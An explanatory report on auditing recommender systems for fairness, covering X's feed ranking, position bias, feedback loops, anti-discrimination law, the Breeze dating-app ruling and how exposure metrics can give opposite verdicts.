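# Fairness audits of recommender systems: what to check, who should run them and how to report the results

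## How recommender systems can treat people unfairly, and what an audit is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a larger collection. Music services use recommenders to fill playlists, shops to choose which products to display, job sites to match vacancies with applicants, and social networks to order posts and decide who sees which advert. Because users see only a small part of the collection, the software also determines which singers, sellers and job applicants get seen. A fairness audit checks whether a recommender treats some of the people it affects worse than a stated standard allows.

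*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) traces the concern to the 1990s, when scholars began to ask which social and political values search engine rankings reflected. Recommenders at first looked like part of the solution. Michael Ekstrand, a computer scientist who has studied them since the late 2000s, told the podcast Recsperts in 2023 that people then hoped recommenders would create economic opportunity. Someone who made niche goods and had depended on craft shows within driving distance could find buyers across the country if software matched them. Ekstrand later began to worry about whether that opportunity reached many makers or only a few.

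### From a stock of posts to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, so outsiders can trace a single post through the stages. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) did this for the 2025 version of the code in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. They traced a reply by a subscriber with the blue checkmark, which X sells, toward the feed of a viewer who does not follow that subscriber.

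When the viewer opens the feed, the software first collects about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the viewer follows, and the rest come from strangers, whose posts it finds with models of users' interests and past interactions. The reply is among the strangers' posts and comes through one of about 35 sources. A post that none of the sources retrieves cannot appear, however much the viewer would have liked it. A first round of filtering then removes duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the viewer has already seen. This requires little more than the age of each post and a record of what the software has shown.

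Next comes scoring. A model predicts how likely the viewer is to like the post, reply to it, repost it and so on, 15 predictions in all, from data that include the author's checkmark. The score is a weighted sum of these predictions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the probability of one action, and each w is the weight X gives that action. The rewritten code that X (2026) released in January and updated in May keeps this formula. Its model learns what is relevant from the viewer's history of likes, replies and shares. Actions such as blocking or reporting an author have negative weights.

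The weights can change which posts rank higher. Bekavac and Mayer cite a document from the time of the 2023 release in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose one post has a 4 percent chance of a like and no chance of a reply, while another has a 2 percent chance of a like and a 0.1 percent chance of a reply. If a like counts as 1, the scores are 0.040 and 0.047. The second post ranks higher, although half as many viewers would like it. This shifts attention from authors whose posts only get likes to authors who provoke replies.

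The software then adjusts the score of the subscriber's reply. With the default settings in the code, it multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original score. A second round of filtering can remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as spam, gore, adult or violent. Finally, the software sorts the remaining posts by score and inserts adverts and suggested accounts to follow at fixed places.

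Bekavac and Mayer had access to X's code but could not establish whether paying for a blue checkmark helps an author. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with a checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run. The scoring model still uses the checkmark as an input, but X has not released the model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the checkmark helps, if at all.

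### Who can lose out

Users are the most obvious people a recommender system can treat unfairly. *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, Bauer, Said and Zangerle's report on a 2024 seminar, includes the case of a shop that keeps recommending more expensive products to one group of customers than to another, straining the first group's budgets.

Recommender systems can also be unfair to providers, the people and businesses that supply the items, such as artists, sellers, employers, advertisers and authors. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a marketplace that raises its total sales by promoting popular brands while making highly rated products from small, minority-owned businesses hard to find. Customers may not notice anything wrong, but the problem is serious for the sellers because, as *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile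 Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) points out, many businesses and individuals rely on such platforms for their income.

A recommender can also be unfair to the people its items are about, even if they neither use it nor supply anything to it. For example, if a news service gives articles about men more prominence than comparable articles about women, it disadvantages the women featured, regardless of who writes or reads the articles.

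The roles overlap. On a job site, an applicant is a user when she browses vacancies and a provider when the site shows her profile to a recruiter. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) examines such a site and identifies others with an interest in it, including the colleges that train applicants and the government that legislates against discrimination in hiring.

### Position, attention and the feedback loop

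A recommender can harm people by ranking them low, even without removing them from a list, because attention falls quickly with position. Auditors measure exposure, the share of users' attention that an item or group receives. They give high positions more weight than low ones, and their formulas differ mainly in how steeply the weight falls with position.

Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the drop comes from position alone in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*. They used ten million recommendations of research articles on two services, Sowiport and JabRef. Users saw the recommendations in lists of six, and the recommender shuffled about half of the lists. In a shuffled list, every place holds equally relevant articles on average, so if position had no effect, users would click all six places equally often. On Sowiport, users clicked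 the top place 0.189 percent of the time, 53 percent more than the 0.123 percent that an even spread would give. On JabRef, the excess was 87 percent.

Relevance also affected what users clicked. A position drew about 29 percent more clicks when the shuffle put the most relevant article there. Two earlier, smaller user studies had found that position mattered little or not at all, but in one of them the researchers had encouraged participants to examine the lists closely. The effect of position therefore varies with the service and with how carefully people look, so it is better for an auditor to measure it than to assume a figure.

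The order of a list can affect who gets a job. In *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets*, Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in a large online labour market where workers could bid for one of the top three places in an employer's list of applications. The platform randomly chose which employers saw the reordered list and whether the paid applications carried a label, so the researchers could separate the effect of the position from that of the label. The higher position alone raised a worker's chance of being hired by 32.5 percent. Paid placement, including the label, helped workers by getting them interviews. Among workers who were interviewed, those who had paid for a place were no more likely to be hired. Employers did not hire more people overall, so workers at the top of the list gained jobs at the expense of other applicants.

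Position also affects the data from which the system learns. Suppose two products are equally good. Of every 100 shoppers, 60 look at the first place and 40 at the second, and half of those who look will click. The log then holds 30 clicks for the first product and 20 for the second. A model that treats raw clicks as a measure of appeal will rate the first product 50% higher and keep it on top, where it will collect still more clicks. The data therefore reinforces the original ranking, even if that ranking came from chance, an old prejudice or an earlier start. Engineers who are aware of the problem can correct for it by estimating how many clicks each place attracts by itself.

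Something similar can happen to users. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), popular items become more dominant with each turn of the feedback loop, and recommendations keep getting worse for user groups that start at a disadvantage, partly because users who generate less data give the model less information for correcting its errors.

The size of this effect in practice is less certain than the argument suggests. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes the evidence as sparse and often contradictory. In its simulated shop, where the recommender retrains on its own customers' purchases, most of the algorithms tested concentrated sales on fewer products, even as individual customers bought a wider range of things. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, found a similar pattern with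 retail and music data. Variety increased for each person, and overall concentration often increased too, depending on the algorithm and the market. Both studies are simulations that measure concentration on popular items. They don't show whether the unpopular items come disproportionately from women, small firms or one ethnic group, which somebody has to check on the actual service.

### Bias and unfairness

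Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish bias from unfairness, though everyday speech treats them as the same thing. They call data, a measurement or a model biased if it departs systematically from its intended target. Clicks, for example, are a biased measure of quality because items at the top of a list get extra clicks due to their position. They call a system unfair if it treats people in a way that falls short of some moral, legal or ethical standard.

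Bias and unfairness can occur separately. X's 48-hour limit biases the feed against older posts, but it is hard to name anyone it treats unfairly. Conversely, a music service with few women in its catalogue may recommend them in exactly the proportion they appear there. The recommendations then show no statistical bias relative to the catalogue, but a musician may object that women are scarce because of discrimination and that the service should not pass it on. Ekstrand and colleagues use the term "societal bias" for the gap between the world as it is and the world as it would be without illegitimate discrimination, but measuring that gap requires first deciding what that better world looks like. Engineers may even add a bias on purpose, for instance by ranking new artists higher to offset the advantage of established ones.

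No measurement can determine which standard of fairness to apply. A seller might claim a higher ranking because a contract promises it, because she started at a disadvantage, because she has contributed more to the platform, or because her goods would please users most. Ekstrand and colleagues take these four grounds from the economist Hervé Moulin, and each could produce a different ranking. The law settles only some cases. Under US anti-discrimination law, a plaintiff can bring a claim by showing that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law forbids discrimination. This first step does not require proof of intent, but it is not enough to win the case.

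Bauer and colleagues conclude that "full" fairness does not exist, and that an evaluation can support conclusions only about the one defined problem it addresses.

### What makes a check an audit

An audit is a check against a stated standard that produces evidence and ends in a conclusion someone can act on. The Australian consumer regulator's investigation of the hotel site Trivago is an example. Its standard was the rule that a business must not mislead consumers. Its evidence came from inspecting the ranking algorithm, which favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. The investigation concluded that Trivago had misled its customers, a finding a regulator can act on.

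DRCF's *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from a forum of four British regulators, uses "audit" loosely to mean any assessment of an algorithmic system, from reading a company's governance documents to testing outputs or inspecting code. According to the paper, an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but no assurance. DRCF found few specific rules for auditors to apply outside closely regulated sectors such as health and aviation.

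A risk assessment differs from an audit. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms that more than 45 million people in the EU use each month must assess the risks their services create, including risks to fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce them. Each company does its own assessment, much of which concerns harms that might arise. It can list discrimination as a risk without anyone having measured a gap between two groups. The DSA also requires yearly audits of these platforms.

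Routine testing is not enough to find unfair treatment either. Companies usually test a recommender by splitting users at random between two versions and keeping the version that draws more clicks on average. An average can hide losses for a minority of users. If a new version leads nine in ten users to make one more click a week and the tenth to make three fewer, the average rises by 0.6 clicks and the company keeps the new version.

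An audit can also test the wrong metric. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) studies Timee, a Japanese platform for one-off shifts, where workers mark jobs as favourites and receive a notice when a shift opens. A recommender that maximises favourites concentrates attention on popular jobs with few openings, while employers with shifts to fill are overlooked. In the paper's simulation, 57.6 percent of job-seekers found work in each round under that design, compared with 70.0 percent under a design that steered attention towards unfilled shifts.

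There are three kinds of audit, depending on who does the work. In an in-house audit, the company that builds or operates the system examines it with its own staff. In a hired independent audit, the company pays a separate firm to examine it. In an outside audit, researchers, journalists, campaigners or authorities examine the system without being hired or directed by the company. In 2021, for example, *Wall Street Journal* reporters set 100 bots to watch TikTok videos and recorded what the app recommended next.

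An audit follows the same steps whoever runs it. The auditor first sets the scope by deciding which people and which treatment to examine, and whom to compare those people with. For a site that recommends job candidates to recruiters, *De-centering the (Traditional) User* suggests asking whether the site is as likely to recommend qualified candidates from a protected group as equally qualified candidates from outside it. Next, the auditor finds out who belongs to which group, measures the gap between the groups and estimates how much of it could be due to chance. The auditor then compares the gap with the standard to judge whether it amounts to a failure. Finally, the auditor reports the finding, with the evidence, to people who can act on it.

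The company decides whether to fix the problems an audit finds, and it does not always do so. DRCF heard that audits sometimes lead to too little action, particularly because the people affected have no means of redress. Finally, the auditor repeats the measurement to check whether any fix worked, and because the system will have changed in the meantime. For example, Elon Musk said in March 2023 that X's algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours.

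## Choosing which kinds of unfairness to check

To set the scope of an audit, the auditor replaces the question of whether a recommender is fair with narrower questions. Each covers one fairness category, a kind of unfairness defined by whom it affects, what those people receive and whom the auditor compares them with. Changing any of these can change the verdict. Suppose women make 20 percent of the songs on a music service and get 20 percent of the exposure. The service passes if the auditor compares women's exposure with their share of the catalogue. But if women make 30 percent of the songs that listeners play to the end, the service fails a comparison based on what listeners enjoy. Neither check would show whether the service recommends less suitable songs to older listeners than to younger ones.

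### From a general worry to a short list

A platform usually runs several recommenders, so the auditor first decides which to examine. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, count at least six YouTube features that make recommendations, including the homepage, search and autoplay. Each has its own development team and objectives, so a result for one may not hold for another.

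The auditor then lists the people the recommender affects and asks what each of them could lose. *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on fairness in recommender systems, uses the scholar Kate Crawford's distinction between harms of allocation and harms of representation. A job site causes harms of allocation if it recommends lower-paid jobs to women than to men, or if it shows one employer's adverts to suitable candidates less often than a similar employer's. A news feed causes harms of representation if it shows an ethnic group mainly in stories about crime.

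Some worries are too vague to test. Meßmer and Degeling turn them into scenarios that name the affected person, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequence. In one example, they start with "mental well-being", which nobody can measure in a feed, and develop it into a scenario where a young adult in a personal crisis sees an excessive amount of content about self-harm in their timeline. An auditor can test for this by counting how many items in the timeline are about self-harm.

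The slide deck *Algorithm Audits* (2025) arranges such concerns in an "ethical matrix", with the affected parties down the side and their concerns across the top. The auditor asks the parties what worries them and colours the cells to mark the most serious risks. A small matrix for a job site might look like this, with invented grades in place of colours:

| Party | Lost opportunities | Poorly matched results | Stereotyping |
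|---|---|---|---|
| Job-seekers browsing vacancies | Women see fewer well-paid jobs than equally qualified men (high) | Older users get vacancies that ignore their experience (medium) | The site steers women towards care work whatever they search for (high) |
| Candidates whom recruiters browse | Ethnic-minority candidates rank below equally qualified candidates (high) | Recruiters contact candidates about jobs in the wrong field (low) | The site presents foreign-trained candidates as beginners (medium) |
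| Employers | Small firms' vacancies reach fewer suitable people than large firms' (medium) | Rural firms get applicants who live too far away (low) | No concern raised |

No audit can cover every cell for every group, so the auditor ranks the combinations by severity of harm, number of people affected and legal duty. These criteria can conflict. A ranking error that keeps 200 people from getting a job may deserve attention before one that shows two million people an uninteresting vacancy. A company cannot drop the check for a legally protected group just because the group is small.

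For each cell on the list, the auditor writes down the group, the outcome, the comparison and the largest acceptable gap. An entry for the job site might cover women and men whose profiles meet the stated requirements of engineering vacancies. The outcome is the exposure each profile receives from recruiters in a month. Women should receive as much exposure per profile as men, and a shortfall of more than 5 percent counts as a failure.

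Before seeing any results, the auditor needs to write down which groups, outcomes and comparisons to test. With ten groups, three outcomes and two possible comparisons, there are 60 possible tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, about three of them would show a gap by chance even if the system treated everyone alike. Choosing the tests afterwards would let a hostile auditor publish only those three, or let a company publish only the tests its system passed.

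The written scope should also name in advance which explanations for a gap are acceptable. *Algorithm Audits* sets out a procedure in which an auditor who finds a big gap asks whether a valid factor explains it, adjusts for that factor and measures again, as often as needed. For example, an employer might say that it selected more men because the men who applied had more work experience. That may be a good reason, but after enough rounds of adjustment almost any gap will shrink, including one that discrimination caused.

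Statistics cannot determine how large a gap between groups to tolerate. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), which Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology wrote for the Dutch equality body, points out that with thousands of people in each group, a difference of 0.001 in selection rates can be statistically significant. Somebody still has to judge whether the difference matters in practice and morally. In the report's example of CV screening, an algorithm selects 60 percent of men and 33 percent of women. Most people could object to that gap without a threshold, but they would need one to decide whether to object if the rates were 60 and 57 percent.

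### The groups the law puts on the list

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. An algorithm discriminates directly if it uses a variable, such as sex, that expressly refers to a protected group. Developers can prevent this by leaving such variables out, according to *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), the equality body's summary of Weerts's report. Indirect discrimination is harder to spot because it comes from a practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It is lawful only if the company can justify it. Intent is irrelevant to both, as de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*.

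The groups an auditor has to consider depend on what the system recommends. EU directives forbid discrimination by ethnic origin and sex both at work and, with some exceptions, in the supply of goods and services. They forbid discrimination by religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work. EU rules on age discrimination therefore apply to a job site's recommendations but not to a music service's.

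National law can protect people on more grounds. The Dutch Equal Treatment Act also covers political affiliation, nationality and marital status. Custers (2024) notes in *Discriminatiegronden in het digitale tijdperk* that the Dutch constitution lists several grounds and then adds "any ground whatsoever". The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess risks to the right to non-discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also mentions language, social origin and property.

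In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal laws protect disabled people and workers aged 40 or over, and housing law protects families with children. These laws apply mainly to jobs, housing and credit, so a job site has much stricter legal duties than a music service.

The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing rules against disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that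 receive federal money.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that people can bring disparate impact claims over housing. Workers and tenants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. A company that drops these checks from its audit because federal enforcement has weakened could still face those claims.

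### How the list changes with the system

On a job site, the most urgent checks are whether equally qualified people see the same vacancies and are seen equally often by recruiters, because of both legal duty and the severity of the harm. In 2025, the Dutch equality body ruled that Facebook had discriminated indirectly against women in how it showed job adverts. The difficult part is deciding who counts as equally qualified. If an auditor compares people by years of experience, and earlier employers turned women away, the effects of that discrimination will look like a legitimate reason to treat women differently.

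A music service has fewer legal duties, and people disagree more about the right comparison. Artists want exposure, listeners want songs they like, and the service wants subscribers to stay. An auditor might compare women's exposure with their share of the catalogue, or new artists' exposure with that of established artists whose songs listeners finish as often. The auditor might also compare the quality of recommendations for older and younger listeners. No law specifies how much of listeners' attention new artists deserve before they have an audience, so someone has to decide.

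For an online marketplace, one of the most important comparisons is between the platform's own products and those of rival sellers, because the company that ranks the products may also sell some of them. An audit that looked only at protected characteristics such as sex and ethnicity would miss this kind of unfairness. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, list fifteen objectives that can lead a platform to give different advice from an independent adviser, including selling its own offers and charging for prominence. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids platforms designated as gatekeepers to rank their own products more favourably than rivals'.

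Sellers often cannot tell whether a rival ranks higher because of relevance, payment or favouritism, so the audit should examine paid and unpaid placements separately. It should also check whether the system steers some buyers towards more expensive products and how visible small minority-owned sellers are.

A dating app recommends its users to each other. Someone the app rarely shows loses chances to meet a partner, and auditors have no qualification or catalogue share to compare that person's exposure with. The Dutch app Breeze faced this problem when it suspected that its own algorithm was unfair.

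### The Breeze case

Breeze is a dating app founded in 2020 by graduates of Delft University of Technology. It had about 30,000 active users a month at the time of the case. The app shows each user a handful of profiles a day. When two users like each other, it skips the chat stage, arranges a date and charges them for the match. People on many other apps can keep rejecting profiles until they find some they like, but Breeze users can choose only from the few its algorithm offers each day, so the algorithm can do more harm if it leaves people out.

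Breeze became suspicious after a survey and a check of its app. In the survey, some users said they saw too little ethnic diversity among their suggested matches. The check then found that the app was probably less likely to show dark-skinned users than light-skinned ones. The algorithm had no access to photos or ethnicity, but it learned from profile texts and from whom people liked. Breeze assumed that many people prefer partners of their own ethnicity. If so, dark-skinned users would get fewer likes because most users were light-skinned, and an algorithm that favours profiles likely to lead to a match would show them less.

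Breeze worried that a correction might itself be unlawful. Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI* quotes a post by Breeze analyst Thomas Crul, who explained that levelling measures could count as forbidden preferential treatment. So Breeze reported itself to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body whose rulings are advisory. It asked whether it could change the algorithm to promote diversity, and how far it could go in raising dark-skinned users' chances of a match.

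The Institute ruled in September 2023 that equality law applied because Breeze provides a service, and that a service that works sufficiently worse for one group gives that group less access. It found indirect discrimination because the algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often, but no direct discrimination because the algorithm did not use ethnicity. The Institute said that users may have ethnic preferences in choosing a date, but that Breeze may not amplify them.

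Breeze had asked for permission to remove the effect. The Institute required it to do so, because Breeze had offered no justification for the effect. The Institute did not consider this preferential treatment, since Breeze would show dark-skinned users only as often as everyone else.

The ruling rests on little evidence, because the Institute accepted Breeze's account without any statistical test of the gap. It also did not decide whether the discrimination was illegal. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have had a defence if it could show that finding people dates was a legitimate aim, that the algorithm served this aim and that no less harmful method would have worked. A written scope would have required someone to establish the size of the problem first.

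It would also have required choosing a comparison, which the ruling leaves open. Suppose the app shows the average light-skinned user's profile 50 times a week and the average dark-skinned user's 30 times. Viewers like the first profile 10 percent of the time and the second 8 percent. If everyone deserves equal exposure, the dark-skinned user is 20 showings short. If exposure should be proportional to the rate of likes, that user should get 40 showings. Users' preferences then account for 10 of the 20 missing showings, and the app's amplification for the other 10.

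By the Institute's reasoning, a dating app clearly should not amplify its users' ethnic preferences. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius find it unclear whether an app may reproduce those preferences without amplifying them. They consider proportionality a poor fit for dating because it implies that some ethnic groups have more merit than others.

An audit could also compare only people who are equally active on the app. This seems sensible because an app should not have to show the profiles of people who have left, but it would hide part of the harm if people who get few matches lose interest and log in less.

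Crul said in a conference talk, *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)*, that by 2024 Breeze had sought expert advice and was trying to audit the system without breaking privacy law, which restricts the use of ethnicity data. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest weakening the algorithm's preference for popular profiles. This does not require ethnicity data, but nobody has shown that it would reduce discrimination on a dating app.

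They also point to a possible barrier outside the algorithm. Breeze used to send couples only to bars, which may have put off Muslim users who avoid alcohol. It has since let people choose their own meeting place. Measuring exposure would not have revealed this barrier, but a user could have pointed it out when the auditor was filling in the matrix.

### How teams choose in practice

Practitioners inside large companies often choose less deliberately. For *Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025), Yan, Wang and colleagues interviewed 11 machine learning practitioners at seven large technology companies in 2022. The practitioners typically began with biases they suspected from experience and wrote their own tests for them, creating more than five new metrics per project. "Most of the metrics we developed are intuition-based," one said. Nine of the 11 spent roughly 5 percent of their working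 time on bias, and the other two spent up to 10 percent.

All the companies had a fairness team, but it usually gave feedback after the model had reached online testing, and most of the practitioners could decide whether to act on it. About half had trouble reusing metrics that colleagues had built, partly because nobody had recorded what the metrics were for. One practitioner said it was nearly impossible to compare thousands of groups, and another knew of no convincing way to trade one group's interests against another's. The study shows that a check can depend on what one engineer happens to suspect, but its sample is small, includes only technical staff and predates the first yearly DSA audits, so it cannot show how common these habits are now.

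Jessie Smith, Lex Beattie and Henriette Cramer tried to give such teams a better starting point. In a 2023 study that forms part of Smith's dissertation, they interviewed 15 practitioners who worked on recommendations at Spotify. Each participant picked a familiar system and a possible harm, then worked through a decision tree. The tree asked whether the concern was about users or providers, and about individuals or groups. For groups of providers, it then asked whether the problem was which items the system recommended or how high it ranked them. The researchers revised the tree five times during the interviews.

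They built it from 24 papers that introduced fairness metrics. Fourteen dealt with providers, nine with users and one with both. For users and for individual providers, there were too few papers to support the later branches. Any ready-made menu of metrics has this limitation, since a team that starts from published metrics is more likely to check what researchers have already studied. Smith concludes that practitioners who want a fairer system most need help deciding which kind of fairness they care about, how to measure it and whose interests come first.

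The dissertation's other studies show why that step is hard. Smith and colleagues studied 23 practitioners at Kiva, a site where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. They found many ways to make its recommendations fairer, each of which would favour different people. In a later study, Smith interviewed 21 experts, 10 from universities and 11 from industry. Some said that managers chose the definition of fairness, and that it was easier to get executives to accept simple metrics. One said that legal definitions of disadvantaged groups came from higher up, so the people designing the algorithm might have no say.

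Smith calls the result "pragmatic fairness", meaning an evaluation that is good enough within a company's limits. This is a reasonable way to get a first audit done, but it becomes a problem if the company only ever runs the check that is easiest to explain. That is another reason to keep the full matrix and record why any cell was left out.

In *Towards a Stakeholder-Centered Auditing Framework for Assessing Fairness in (Music) Recommender Systems* (2026), Wiratama plans to review the literature and interview artists, listeners and streaming services, build an audit framework from their answers, and test it with them on scenarios. The paper does not yet show that people with conflicting goals can agree on what to check.

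### Who should choose

Engineers have a good claim to choose which kinds of unfairness to check, because they know what the system does and which data exist. But their employers reward them for things other than fairness. One of Smith's experts saw a conflict of interest between the teams that want to ship a model quickly and the auditors who might delay it, and thought it best to keep the two groups separate.

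The practitioners whom Yan and colleagues interviewed valued their legal teams for giving definite refusals, whereas advice from fairness teams was often hard to apply. But anti-discrimination law hardly addresses new artists or small sellers, and it does not specify how to measure discrimination in a digital system. According to *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, in the university magazine Cursor, Weerts concluded that mathematical fairness methods overlap with legal tests but cannot by themselves demonstrate or prevent discrimination. A lawyer therefore cannot pick a metric and treat a pass as proof that the system is lawful.

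The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute that advises parliament, argues that the choice of fairness metric belongs in public debate. Its *Non discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022) argues that no metric is more correct than another, because the choice depends on one's idea of fairness and is therefore political. The argument is strongest for systems that control access to jobs or housing. Parliament is unlikely to debate every music recommender, but a regulator could require companies to publish their choices and the reasons for them.

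The people affected know about losses that others overlook, as Breeze's survey showed. In another of Smith's studies, researchers held focus groups with 13 content creators and dating app users and used their experiences of unfairness to develop possible metrics. Smith thinks the approach is promising but has not yet tried it on a working system.

Some of the experts Smith interviewed had doubts. One said that a little-known provider might ask for more exposure even after getting a fair share. Another pointed out that individuals cannot see patterns that only appear across a whole group. Companies also worry that asking users about unfairness could bring bad publicity, and they may have only two weeks before a launch.

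These are good reasons not to let any one party set the pass mark for its own complaint, but much weaker reasons to leave people out when the auditor lists the harms. A provider with a selfish motive can still report a real problem, and the auditor can measure it across the group. The affected people should help fill in and rank the matrix, which should include at least what the law requires, and engineers should advise on what they can measure. A named person outside the team that built the system should make the final choice, sign the written scope and have to defend what it omits.

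## Turning a fairness question into a number

Once the written scope names the group, the outcome and the comparison, the auditor needs a fairness metric, a formula that turns them into a number. Several formulas often fit the same scope, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same list. Suppose a job site shows recruiters these eight candidates:

| Place | Group | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
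| 1 | A | 0.95 | 1.000 |
| 2 | A | 0.90 | 0.631 |
| 3 | A | 0.75 | 0.500 |
| 4 | B | 0.70 | 0.431 |
| 5 | A | 0.60 | 0.387 |
| 6 | B | 0.58 | 0.356 |
| 7 | B | 0.57 | 0.333 |
| 8 | B | 0.55 | 0.315 |

Relevance here is the share of recruiters the site predicts would find the candidate suitable. It averages 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B. The site sorts the candidates strictly by relevance, as most recommenders try to do.

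Auditors often judge a ratio between two groups by the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. The agencies generally treated a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of a discriminatory effect. Whether Group B passes this rule of thumb depends on what the auditor counts.

### Places and exposure

The simplest metric compares selection rates, the share of each group's candidates who get a place:

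ratio = (B's places ÷ B's candidates) ÷ (A's places ÷ A's candidates)

If the site chose from 40 qualified candidates in each group, both groups have a rate of 10 percent, so the ratio is 1.00 and B passes. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, uses a ratio of this kind.

A perfect ratio between two groups' selection rates can hide earlier exclusion. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024), in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, describe an employer who hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female candidates. The ratio is 1.00, even if women stay away because of the employer's reputation. They recommend also comparing the applicants with the wider population. Their method comes from Eticas.ai, an audit firm with an interest in promoting it, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

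Counting places also treats last place as equal to first. Measuring exposure corrects this, and a common formula for the weight of each place is:

exposure = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + place)

First place counts as 1 unit of exposure, third place as a half and seventh place as a third. Group A's exposure adds up to 2.52 and group B's to 1.44. The ratio of B's exposure to A's is 0.57, so B fails.

This discount is a convention borrowed from search engine evaluation, and recruiters on a given site may lose interest faster or more slowly than it implies. It also depends only on position, which is not all that affects attention. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites research showing that an item that stands out visually attracts more attention than its position would predict. On a job site, a candidate with a highlighted profile might get more views in fifth place than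 the formula predicts.

### Exposure relative to relevance

Group A could object that its candidates suit more recruiters and so deserve more exposure. A third metric therefore divides each group's average exposure, E, by its average relevance, R:

ratio = (E_B ÷ R_B) ÷ (E_A ÷ R_A) = (0.359 ÷ 0.6) ÷ (0.629 ÷ 0.8) = 0.76

The difference in relevance explains part of the gap in exposure, but B still fails.

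A list sorted by relevance can fail a fairness test based on relevance. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, show why with six job applicants. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The women are on average 4 percent less relevant, but sorting puts them in the bottom three places, where the discount above gives them 45 percent less exposure. The discount depends only on a candidate's place in the list, so small differences in relevance can produce large differences in exposure.

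Often no single order can match exposure to relevance. Singh and Joachims propose varying the order at random from one viewing to the next, so that exposure matches relevance on average. An auditor should therefore add up exposure over many lists before judging a system.

The choice of discount can decide the verdict. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, list several discounts in common use. Applied to the eight candidates, they give these ratios of B to A:

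| Weight of place r | By exposure | By exposure per unit of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ÷ log₂(1 + r) | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 9 − r | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 to the power r − 1 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 to the power r − 1 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 1 ÷ r | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The two rows with powers assume that a recruiter who has looked at one candidate has an 80 or 90 percent chance of going on to the next. If recruiters are patient, B easily passes on exposure per unit of relevance. The auditor should estimate the discount from the site's own data, for example by shuffling some lists as Collins and colleagues did, and settle on it before calculating any gap.

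The ratio also depends on the scale of the relevance scores. Adding 1 to every score would leave the candidates in the same order but lower the ratio from 0.76 to 0.64. Dividing by relevance makes sense only if zero means no relevance and a score of 0.8 means twice as much relevance as 0.4. A predicted share of satisfied recruiters meets this condition, but the raw output of a ranking model often does not.

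### When relevance carries the bias

More seriously, the relevance scores may contain the discrimination the auditor is looking for. Singh and Joachims concede in a footnote that the women's slightly lower scores might come from 3 percent of employers being biased against women, but they leave this problem aside. If the site learns relevance from recruiters' choices, every recruiter who passes over a good candidate because of her sex lowers her score.

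The feedback loop between rankings and clicks can lower it further. In the master's thesis *Algorithmic bias in Recommender Systems*, Petrov (2026) notes that records of past interactions reflect the biases of the system that produced them.

In both cases the metric makes the system look fairer than it is, and the more the scores undervalue group B, the fairer it looks. Suppose unbiased recruiters would have given group B an average relevance of 0.7, but the site's scores average 0.6. Dividing by 0.7 would give a ratio of 0.65, but the auditor divides by 0.6 and gets 0.76.

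Equal selection rates can also mask errors. Galdon Clavell and colleagues imagine a company known for not hiring women, so that only very strong female candidates apply. The company then makes sure it accepts men and women at the same rate. A model trained on its decisions learns a higher standard for women, but its selection rates are equal, so the ratio shows no problem.

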